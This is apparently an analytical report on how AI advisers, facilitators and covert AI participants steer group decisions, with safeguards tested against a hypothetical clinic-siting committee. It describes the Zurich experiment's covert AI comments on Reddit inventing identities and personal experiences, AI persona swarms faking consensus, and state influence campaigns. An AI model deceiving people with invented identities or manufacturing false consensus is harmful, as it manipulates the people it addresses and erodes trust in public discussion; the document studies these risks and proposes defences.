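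The two large findings are compatible. Anthropic's trial shows that people will follow a lean chosen by coin flip, so their agreement is no evidence that the lean is sound. *DeliberationBench* suggests that current models' leans are often sound, at least on American public policy. It is hard to say whether they would also be sound on where to put a clinic, because the best site depends on local facts that a model may not have and on what the members want.

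### Nine people with the same adviser

Neither experiment on advice tested a committee, so the following calculation is an inference from the individual results. Suppose that nine committee members each consult an AI adviser and then vote without talking to one another. Suppose also that each member follows the adviser's lean with a probability of 0.86, the figure from Anthropic's four analytical choices, independently of the others.

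If all nine have the same adviser, or advisers with the same lean, a majority will vote for the favoured option unless at least five members go against it. The chance of a majority for that option is

P = Σ C(9, k) × 0.86ᵏ × 0.14⁹⁻ᵏ, for k from 5 to 9

which comes to 99.6 per cent. C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of nine. Pooling nine judgements normally cancels out individual errors, but here the members have an influence in common, and pooling makes the outcome more certain to follow it.

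If a separate coin flip sets each adviser's lean, every member is equally likely to vote north or south, and so is the majority. This prevents the advisers from consistently steering the committee towards one site. But each adviser still influences its member just as much, so the committee's decision would mostly reflect nine coin flips instead of the members' own judgement.

In the first committee, where members share a lean, at least eight of the nine would vote the same way 63 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent in the second, where leans are independent. The first committee's chair would probably mistake a near-unanimous vote for strong evidence in favour of the site. Anthropic's researchers warn of this kind of false consensus among teams that rely on the same model, according to 凤凰网.

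The 99.6 per cent figure depends heavily on the 0.86 probability that a member follows the adviser, which may be too high for a choice that members care about. If the two options are otherwise equally attractive, the 17-point effect on the final recommendation means that people follow the adviser about 58.5 per cent of the time. At that rate, the majority would side with a shared adviser in about 70 per cent of committees. This is still a large effect, although a trial with 50 people could not clearly detect the weak influence on individuals that produces it.

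Real advisers are probably closer to the shared case than to the coin flips, since even different models mostly leaned the same way in De Marzo and colleagues' tests. Discussion before the vote could weaken or strengthen the agreement. A member who knows that the southern site floods could break it, but members who hear the adviser's arguments from several colleagues may become more confident in them.

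## Covert AI participants in real online discussions

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI-written comments to answer posts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Unlike the people in the experiments on facilitators and advisers, the forum's members did not know they were taking part in a study.

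### The r/ChangeMyView experiment

A poster who reconsiders, even partly, can award a "delta" to the comment that prompted it. The Zurich team used deltas to measure persuasion, according to its summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). The team randomly assigned each post one of three kinds of AI comment. Generic comments used only the post. Personalised comments also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, as guessed from their earlier messages. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas.

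Generic comments earned a delta 17 per cent of the time and personalised ones 18 per cent, so personal details made no detectable difference. The third kind earned a delta 9 per cent of the time. People who replied directly to a post earned one less than 3 per cent of the time.

That last comparison is the weakest. Every post in the experiment received an AI comment, so the random assignment only compares kinds of AI comment, not AI with people. The software also drafted 16 comments for each post and submitted the one another model judged best, whereas the human average includes hasty replies too. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, a commentary from the University of Melbourne, adds that the study did not account for other bots in the forum or for deleted posts.

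The analysis excluded 583 of the 1,061 posts because they had been deleted, and posters who disliked the replies may have been more likely to delete their posts. Such deletions probably don't explain the whole gap between the AI and human rates. The reported rates imply that AI comments earned roughly 70 deltas on the remaining 478 posts. Even if none of the deleted posts would have produced a delta, the AI rate would be 70 in 1,061, or 6.6 per cent, which is more than twice the human rate.

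A delta for an AI comment doesn't show that the AI changed the outcome, because the poster might have given the same delta to a person an hour later. To measure steering, the team would have had to leave a random set of posts alone and compare how many posters in each group awarded a delta to anyone. Even then, the result would describe individual posters, because r/ChangeMyView doesn't make decisions as a group.

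The AI's advantage in persuasion is probably real, though, and has probably grown since the Zurich study, which used models from 2024. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems were reliably more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters in experiments with 6,923 people.

### The objections

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told members in April. The AI's personas included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the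 subject was important enough to justify going ahead.

Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics" she had seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University was more concerned about the forum itself, and asked whether members would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could do its job if they didn't. If members suspect one another of being bots, honest arguments from real people will also become less persuasive.

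The university formally warned the lead researcher but at first said suppressing the findings would be disproportionate, since the risks were minimal. It later said the results would not be published, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The faculty's ethics committee told SWI swissinfo.ch that it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand.

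### Invented experience

Reddit allowed the moderators to release the AI's comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used a language model to label all 1,532 comments. In 43 per cent, the AI claimed an identity of its own, such as a profession, an ethnicity or a history of surviving trauma. In 46 per cent, it referred to the identity of the person it was addressing, and in 67 per cent it did at least one of the two.

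About 65 per cent of the comments appealed to personal experience, which the AI did not have, and 75 per cent appealed to outside sources such as laws or research. Only 4 per cent claimed formal credentials. An invented experience is harder to challenge than an argument or a citation because readers can't check what happened to a stranger. On the clinic committee, the equivalent would be a member who falsely claimed that a flood had trapped them at the southern site.

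The AI disagreed with the poster in 93 per cent of its comments, although 73 per cent also conceded something. Earlier research on human comments in the forum found that agreement and disagreement were about equally common. Jaidka and Ahmed treat the difference as characteristic of the covert agents, but the forum requires every direct reply to challenge some part of the post, which may explain much of it. They did not compare the AI's comments with human ones in the same threads. They also analysed only the text, so they can't tell whether comments with an invented identity were more persuasive than those without one.

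### A false appearance of consensus

The released comments come from 1,515 threads, and the AI nearly always posted just once in a discussion, so it could argue for a view but not make it look popular. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) is about what happens when one operator controls many personas. Its co-authors include Baronchelli and Christakis, whose experiments with agents and bots appear in earlier sections.

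A swarm here means a set of AI agents that keep the same identities over time, pursue a shared goal in different voices, adapt to people's responses, and need little supervision. The agents join separate communities and express the same view in each. Readers see apparently unconnected people agreeing and take this as a sign that the view is widespread or well founded. Some readers then repeat it, which adds real supporters to the invented ones.

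A few hidden personas could change which side appears to have the majority in a small discussion. If 18 people oppose a proposal and 12 support it, seven personas posing as supporters are enough to make support appear to lead by 19 to 18. If only verified residents can vote on the proposal, the personas add no votes and can affect the result only if some residents follow the apparent majority.

Parts of this argument rest on observed cases. Schroeder and colleagues point to deepfakes in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. They also describe a pro-Kremlin network that copied articles across hundreds of websites with few human visitors, apparently so that language models would learn from them. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied a Russia-linked propaganda site that had adopted generative AI. Schroeder and colleagues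 cite the study as evidence that such tools can increase output without making it less credible. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) describes leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company that seems to be using AI to build influence operations aimed at Taiwan and Hong Kong.

These cases show that operators use AI to produce material, and that at least one company appears to want something more ambitious. It is still a forecast that thousands of AI personas could coordinate themselves, improve by trial and error, and change what a population believes. Schroeder and colleagues present the harms as "conditional claims" and say that people's growing scepticism and a move to smaller communities might limit the harm.

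Schroeder and colleagues cite Centola's naming experiment to argue that swarms could tip social norms, but its participants didn't care which name won, so it is weak evidence about political views that people already hold. They also cite the Russian campaign on Twitter in 2016, but 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the material, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that AI removes limits on cost and speed that held back human operators. This may be true, but better and cheaper writing doesn't by itself get a message to people who wouldn't otherwise see it.

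### Campaigns that companies have disrupted

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two campaigns whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. A Russian campaign aimed mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, and an Iranian one focused on the conflict between the United States and Iran.

Some of the Russian campaign's false claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). In one case, the operators said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and gotten schools to hold activities featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right member of the European Parliament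 suggested barring Bandera's admirers from entry (NPR, 2026, *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*).

OpenAI rated the Russian campaign Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The rating comes from the six-level Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign spreads. A politician's response puts a campaign high on the scale whether or not it changes anyone's mind.

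The Russian case also provides little evidence about AI as a participant in discussions. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors. They ran a fake research centre, but much of its published work came from local employees who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. OpenAI said that both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

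The Iranian campaign put AI-written comments into online discussions in English and Persian, but they drew few likes, views or replies. Its operators had more success with articles, using the names of seven invented journalists to place nearly 100 of them in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. According to NPR, OpenAI found that campaigns planting stories in established media reached more people than those relying on fake social media accounts.

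Other operations reported in 2026 followed the same pattern. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts, probably Chinese, that commented on the American debate about data centres but didn't reach a meaningful audience. The operators described in the *June 2026 Threat Report* posed as immigrants, workers, students and mothers, much as the Zurich team's AI had invented identities. In August, OpenAI exposed a Russian front institute that listed experts who included people who had never heard of it. Brandt's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* puts that campaign at the low end of the scale's third level.

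A low view count is stronger evidence that an influence campaign failed than a low number of likes or replies, because someone can read a series of comments, conclude that most people agree with them, and never respond. DiResta (2026) concludes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it remains unclear whether these campaigns change public opinion.

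### Why observation struggles

None of these reports compares a group's decision with that of a similar group that had no covert AI members. Such a comparison would be difficult even for someone with access to every discussion, because operators choose where to intervene. If they target towns that already lean towards the northern clinic site, those towns will choose it more often than others even if the AI has no effect. If they target towns where their side is losing, a campaign that changes people's minds may appear to have had no effect.

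Researchers also can't be sure which discussions contain AI. People in Yan and colleagues' experiment could barely tell AI teammates from human ones, and detection software is also limited. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) tested 223,775 Reddit comments with two detectors, one of which could reliably recognise comments from only one model and the other from only two. The study found no sign that AI comments had increased faster in communities where people seek information than in others, but an equal increase in both would produce the same result.

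Errors in detecting covert AI make its effect look smaller than it is. Suppose covert AI joins 100 of 1,000 local consultations and raises the chance of choosing the northern site from 60 to 75 per cent. A detector correctly flags 50 of those 100 and wrongly flags 45 of the other 900. The northern site would win in about 68 per cent of the flagged consultations and 61 per cent of the rest, so the effect would appear to be 7 percentage points instead of 15.

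The record of disrupted campaigns is also limited to those somebody caught. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a large Chinese operation that ran without OpenAI's model and was discovered through one user's status reports. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators may use different models at different stages, so one company may see only part of a campaign. Outsiders sometimes find cases by luck. Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* describes an investigation that began when someone found a reporter's questions odd and forwarded them to an AI safety group.

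It isn't clear whether relying on detected campaigns makes covert AI look more or less effective than it is. Careless operators are easier to catch, which would make it look less effective, but campaigns that spread widely also attract investigators, which would make it look more effective. The operators' own documents don't resolve this, since the Russians took credit for events they hadn't caused.

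Reddit may have accidentally created a rough comparison group. Its spam filters eventually hid 21 of the Zurich team's 34 accounts from other users, according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, a repost of 404 Media's report. If the team kept posting from the hidden accounts, some posters received AI comments they couldn't see. Researchers could compare the share of these posters who awarded a delta to anyone with the share among posters who could see the AI comment. This would show whether the AI changed minds that human commenters would not have changed anyway. The comparison would require Reddit's records of when it hid each account, and enough posts from the time between Reddit hiding an account and the team noticing.

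## Safeguards and the evidence for each

A committee that knows which of its members are AI systems can try to limit their influence by changing who takes part, what members know about one another, how they discuss and vote, and which AI systems they use. A forum that can't identify its AI members has few ways to do so. Researchers have tested several of these measures, but rarely by comparing what groups of humans and AI systems decide with and without them. Most of the supporting evidence comes from mathematical models and from studies of fish, all-human groups or people tested alone.

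### Adding members with no preference

If uninformed fish can return control from a stubborn minority to the majority, a committee might try adding uninformed people. The clinic committee could invite citizens chosen by lot or staff from a department that neither site would affect.

People chosen by lot would not necessarily be uninformed in the technical sense. One may live next to the southern site. Another may have nothing at stake but still form a firm opinion after an hour of evidence, as citizens in Deliberative Polls often do. That opinion could improve the decision, but only because one more person had judged the evidence. The untrained fish helped the majority by following others, so their effect is not evidence for choosing members by lot.

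People in a meeting can hear how strongly a minority holds its view, which the undecided animals in Couzin's simulations can't detect. An agent with an instant answer to every objection may impress an undecided citizen more than four quiet colleagues do, and the citizen would then strengthen the minority.

A committee could make numbers easier to follow by showing undecided members a count of positions that excludes the agents. Suppose four people favour the southern site, while two people and both agents favour the northern one. An undecided member who looks at three of these eight at random and joins the larger side is equally likely to end up on either. If the member picks the three from only the six people, the chance of joining the southern side is 80 per cent. Nobody seems to have tested such a display.

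Neutral bots would be cheaper than citizens, and an early simulation seemed to support using them. *Quantifying the Impact of Large Language Models on Collective Opinion Dynamics* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2023) simulated people who moved towards opinions close to their own. Some also consulted a language model whose opinion stayed at −1, the most negative value on the scale. Adding agents at random moments reduced the drift towards the model's view by similar amounts, whether the agents held the opposite opinion, a neutral one or a random one.

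However, the neutral agents kept an opinion of exactly zero throughout the simulation. They were committed members with a middle position, so they would have drawn the group towards the middle whatever most people wanted. In a choice between two clinic sites, there is no middle position for such agents to hold.

Neutral bots can also help in a way that has little to do with protecting a majority. *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems* (Fu, Chen and Christakis, 2026) reports that bots with no influence of their own could increase cooperation in a mathematical model. The bots took places in the network that people would otherwise have held, which left the remaining people with fewer contacts. On a committee, this would mean hearing less from one's colleagues. Slightly random bots helped people coordinate in Shirado and Christakis's experiment, but that game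 had no competing sides, so it doesn't show whether bots can protect a majority either.

Language-model agents with no instructions are doubtful substitutes too, because copies of one model share its leanings. For example, five "neutral" copies could all also support the northern site.

### Labelling AI participants

Labeling an AI participant as an AI should reduce its influence if people give less weight to machines than to humans. Whether they do seems to depend on what they are responding to.

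Labelling a message as AI-generated may do little to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about its author. The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label made no significant difference, although nearly everyone who saw the label believed it. Compared with no label, the AI label could plausibly have reduced the effect by about 1.7 points at most, less than a fifth of the total.

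Those readers were alone, had weak opinions on the topics and saw the AI described as an expert, so a plainer label in a meeting might have a different effect. The data are from 2024, and attitudes to AI may have changed since.

Labels seem to matter more when people are deciding how to treat a partner. Chen and colleagues' students were less willing to adopt descriptions from partners they thought were AI. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, found a similar financial penalty for players labelled as AI. Their 2,234 participants, in groups of three, divided 12 points in each of ten rounds. Any two players could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, but every player was human, and nobody knew their own label.

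In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned an average of 72.5 pence a round, about 18 per cent less than the 87.9 pence earned by players labelled human. The gap was nearly twice as large when two of the three players had the human label as when only one did. People made every decision, so the way an AI bargains can't explain the difference.

About 71 per cent of the gap came from players labelled AI receiving smaller shares in the agreements they joined, rather than from their being excluded. They took part in 83.5 per cent of final agreements, compared with 88.2 per cent for players labelled human. Counting who takes part in decisions would therefore miss most of the penalty.

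Godazgar and colleagues found little sign that telling participants an AI player might be acting for a person narrowed the gap. The gap was 14.8 pence in groups told this and 16 pence in groups told the AI was acting on its own. The estimate is imprecise enough that mentioning the person could have halved the gap. Nearly a third of the participants who started are also missing from the analysis, mostly because they dropped out or failed a check, and it is unclear whether the labels affected who left.

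Labelling an AI may therefore reduce its influence at the expense of someone who depends on it. Suppose a patient who is too ill to attend has an agent speak for her on the clinic committee. If members treat the agent as these players treated opponents labelled AI, she will get less of what she wants than if she had attended. It is hard to say how much less, because the players divided money without talking and so could not persuade each other with reasons.

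Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide interactive AI systems to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The European Commission (2026) says in its guidelines that AI agents must disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough, but a sentence in the terms and conditions is not.

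These rules cover an agent that speaks in a meeting much better than they cover a private adviser. The duty doesn't apply when a person passes on what an AI wrote, so a director can present an AI's argument to the board as her own. The European Commission also treats an in-house assistant as obviously artificial to trained staff who know they are using AI. A committee that knows both its agents are artificial may still not know that they run on the same model.

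American state laws are narrower. California's 2019 law requires disclosure only when someone uses a bot to knowingly deceive a person in order to encourage a sale or influence an election, according to MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs*. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve states with laws on companion chatbots, and the laws are already in effect in three of them. Those laws aim mainly to protect minors and would probably not apply to a committee.

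### Limiting numbers and speaking time

A cap on the number of AI members limits both their votes and how large their side appears. Choosing the cap is difficult because estimates of the critical mass vary widely. A cap on members also doesn't cover AIs that act as facilitators or private advisers.

For some purposes, a group may do better with more agents. In Fu and colleagues' model, people in a network repeatedly face a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players gains by exploiting the other but both do better if they cooperate. People tend to copy neighbours who are doing well. Agents scattered through the network reward cooperation and punish exploitation. If each person has k neighbours, and cooperating costs c and gives the other player a benefit b, the share of agents needed to make cooperation the more common behaviour in the long run is

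minimum share = (k × c/b − 1) / (k − 1)

In the paper's worked example, k is 4 and c/b is about 0.29, so agents need to make up roughly 5 per cent of the network, compared with about 17 per cent for neutral bots. Cooperation rises with the share of agents and peaks at 40 to 50 per cent. Beyond that, the agents separate cooperative people from one another, and cooperation stops spreading.

This result does not justify filling half a committee with AI. More cooperation is always better in a Prisoner's Dilemma because it benefits everyone, whereas a committee can agree strongly on the wrong site. The model's agents also aim only to encourage cooperation, and each affects only its neighbours. In Chen and colleagues' study, agents held half the places in one group, close to the model's best share, but that group converged less well than people alone. The two results are compatible because agreeing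 on how to describe a figure is a different task from resisting the temptation to exploit someone.

Limiting AI participants' speaking time gives them fewer chances to repeat their views. If the voter model uses speaking time instead of the number of participants, and six people never change their minds, limiting two AI agents to a tenth of the talking would hold average support for their position among undecided members to 10 per cent. No experiment on mixed groups seems to have varied an AI's speaking time and measured the effect on the group's decision, and *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026) notes that very little is known about conformity to AI agents in groups.

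Word limits may not be enough. In Parisi and colleagues' charity experiment, the facilitator that wrote less shifted at least as much money as the one that wrote more. A facilitator who speaks once, at the right moment, to summarize what the group seems to have agreed could influence the outcome more than a member who talks throughout.

### Private judgments and a formal vote

If members write down their judgments before anyone speaks, the first few speakers can't create an apparent majority that shapes everyone else's starting position. The best evidence comes from an experiment by Deutsch and Gerard, in which students made far fewer errors under group pressure when they had first written down their own answer, even though nobody else would see it.

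Those students were judging lines they could see clearly, so they were right to keep their first answers. Committee members often start with a poor first impression, and writing it down may make them slower to give it up.

A private record does not prevent steering during the discussion that follows, either. The facilitators in the charity experiment seem to have shifted how the money was allocated, even though every participant had first divided it alone. Members also have to make the record before they consult their own AI advisers, because otherwise it may contain the same advice nine times.

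A record of members' views before the meeting lets the committee compare them with the final decision. If four people wrote "south" before the meeting and only one votes for it afterwards, the chair can ask the other three what changed their minds. They may have learned something or have trouble naming a reason.

A formal vote guards against someone announcing a consensus that doesn't exist. An AI facilitator that asks whether everyone can live with the northern site makes silence look like agreement. A secret ballot lets people who went along only outwardly vote as they think, but it can't help with people whose beliefs the AI has already changed.

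A majority rule removes the advantage that a unanimity rule would give to an agent that is unaffected by deadlock. The committee must also decide whether the agents' votes count. Publishing the totals with and without them would at least show when the agents' votes had changed the result.

### Different models for different members

When nine committee members follow the same adviser as readily as Anthropic's analysts did, the majority sides with the adviser 99.6 per cent of the time. Giving each member a different model should reduce that agreement, but only if the models favour different conclusions.

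If each of nine different models independently has an 80 per cent chance of leaning north, a member votes north with probability 0.8 × 0.86 + 0.2 × 0.14, or 71.6 per cent. The majority then votes north 92 per cent of the time. Nine models that mostly lean the same way, as those in De Marzo and colleagues' tests did, are therefore not much safer than one.

Using a variety of models could even do harm if people overestimate how independent the models are. Group members who know they all used the same model may suspect their agreement means little. If they used models from five companies, they may treat their agreement as five independent judgments when it partly results from similar training.

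*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports that small panels of AI advisers improved the accuracy of people's decisions compared with a single adviser, while larger panels brought no further benefit. This finding concerns one person with several advisers and may not hold for a committee whose members each have their own. A committee can test its models by giving each the same briefing paper and counting how often they lean in the same direction.

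### An AI that voices dissent

In Asch's experiment, a single dissenter made it much easier for others to resist a majority that was wrong, even when the dissenter was also wrong. An AI could be that dissenter without the career risk a person might face.

In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried this with 48 people in 12 groups whose members had unequal power. Each group had three "seniors" and one "junior", and the junior believed that the seniors could withhold part of the junior's payment. The instructions gave the seniors reasons to favour a safe option and the junior reasons to favour an ambitious one. Each group made one decision without AI and another with GPT-4o, which posted a counterargument about every eight messages.

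With the AI present, satisfaction with the process rose from 5.10 to 5.55 on a scale from 1 to 7, and satisfaction with the outcome rose from 5.31 to 5.89. Psychological safety rose from 5.38 to 5.65, though that increase could be due to chance, and juniors still felt far less safe than seniors. One junior was glad not to be the only person with a different opinion. A senior found the AI useful at first but ignored it more as the discussion went on.

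None of this shows that the groups decided better. Lee and colleagues had participants rate their own decisions, and people may feel better about a choice simply because somebody raised the other side.

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to 96 people in 24 groups. The groups' decisions matched what the seniors wanted about 80 per cent of the time. The researchers measured how much people wrote and how they felt, but did not test whether the AI changed what groups chose. The larger experiment seems to include the original 12 groups, because juniors' psychological safety with the AI dissenter has the same average (4.08) and spread (2.15) in both papers. The new results for the dissenter are therefore probably not independent confirmation of the earlier ones.

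The extension also included a relay. Juniors could send the AI a private message, which it would rephrase and post as its own view. The AI mixed these messages with counterarguments it had made up, so that the seniors would not be able to tell them apart. Despite this intended protection, the juniors' psychological safety averaged 3.17 with the relay and 4.25 without any AI. They also rated the overall experience lower with the relay, at 2.92 against 3.79.

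Interviews suggest why. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Juniors watched the group dismiss their opinions and couldn't defend them without revealing whose they were. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), which discusses the same experiment, also attributes the juniors' sense of being ignored to seniors discounting opinions they thought came from the AI. Only about 12 juniors used the relay, but the result fits the bargaining experiment, where people represented by AI may have been at a disadvantage because of it.

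An AI dissenter opposes whatever view is leading, so it weakens correct majorities as well as mistaken ones and could tip a close vote. Its tone also matters. Yan and colleagues' contrarian AI made people feel less safe, but Lee and colleagues' dissenter, which mostly asked questions and used a sympathetic tone, did not.

### Minorities who are right

The most serious objection to protecting a group from stubborn minorities is that some of those minorities are right. Uninformed members respond to how many people hold a view rather than to the reasons for it, and better design can't fix this without removing the protection.

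Before any AI members join the clinic committee, all six people on it know that the southern site has a better bus route, lower rent and more parking, and that the northern site is closer to the hospital. If each advantage counts for one point, south leads three to one. One of the six, an engineer, also knows that the southern site floods, which would close the clinic for weeks at a time and counts for minus five. The full scores are therefore −2 for south and 1 for north. But the other five don't know about the flooding and prefer south, so the engineer is alone in holding out for north.

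Adding undecided members works against her. Any three of the six people include at least two who favour south, so a newcomer who looks at three of them and joins the larger side always joins south. An early vote goes five to one against her, and the others may be harder to persuade if they have already written down "south". If an agent had found the flooding in public records instead, a label might lead members to discount its report, or a limit on speaking time might cut it off.

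Overruling such people can do serious harm. Suppose a flooded clinic is ten times as bad as a slightly inconvenient one. A safeguard that always overrules stubborn minorities then does more good than harm only if they are right less than one time in eleven. People who hold out against all their colleagues may well be right more often than that, because holding out is unpleasant and they usually have a reason. An agent's persistence is weaker evidence, since it may persist only because it was instructed to.

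Some safeguards avoid the problem because they correct a false impression of the majority without limiting what anyone can report. Examples are leaving agents out of the count and telling members which advisers run on the same model. A secret vote is safe if it comes after the engineer has spoken and the others have had time to respond. Collecting judgments privately can even help her if the form asks for facts as well as a preferred site, and the chair reads out the facts before the preferences. Using several different models improves the chance that one of them finds the flood records. An AI dissenter might ask what could go wrong at the southern site, which would give the engineer a chance to speak, but it can't supply a fact it doesn't have.

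A group may not use a fact even after someone shares it. In Alsobay and colleagues' experiment, groups with an AI facilitator shared more information but did not choose the best city significantly more often. A single decisive fact may be easier to recognise than the scattered ones in that task. A single fact is also easier to invent, so the committee should check the flood records no matter who mentions them.

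The objection is weaker when members disagree about values. If they differ only over whether short journeys matter more than low rent, nobody holds a fact that would settle the matter, and the case for letting the majority decide is stronger.

### Trial runs with and without the AI

An organisation can measure steering directly by choosing at random which of its committees work with an AI and comparing their decisions with those of the other committees. It doesn't need to know how the influence works, and it can test a safeguard the same way.

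The obstacle is again the number of groups needed. Detecting a rise from 60 to 75 per cent in support for one option takes about 300 committees. Godazgar and colleagues planned for about 666 groups of three to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a small effect, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. Few organisations have that many committees, but some make that many similar decisions. A panel with 300 grant applications could choose at random which ones to discuss with the AI present. Its members might apply the AI's arguments to the other applications, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

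A trial can be much smaller if the AI's preference is also assigned at random. Suppose an AI that argues for north raises support for it from 60 to 75 per cent, and one that argues for south lowers it to 45. The gap between these two kinds of committee is 30 points instead of 15, so about 80 committees give an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. An organisation shouldn't let a coin flip influence its real decisions, so it would have to use practice cases or decisions it has already made. This design measures how far committees follow an AI with a given lean, but not which way the AI would lean without instructions.

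Practice cases can also address the objection about minorities who are right. The organisers can choose cases with a known answer, give the AI a decisive fact in half of them, and instruct it to argue for the worse option in the rest. Ideally, committees would use the fact and resist the argument. If a safeguard makes them ignore the AI equally in both halves, it has reduced steering without improving their judgment.

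Members should know that they are in a trial. European law may also require that they know about the AI. According to the European Commission, the AI Act's research exemption covers only systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. An organisation that tests a product it already uses would still have to meet the disclosure duties.

The results would also apply only to the model in the trial. Language models differ widely, so an update from the provider could suddenly change an AI member's influence, and a committee may be relying on a trial of a model it no longer uses.
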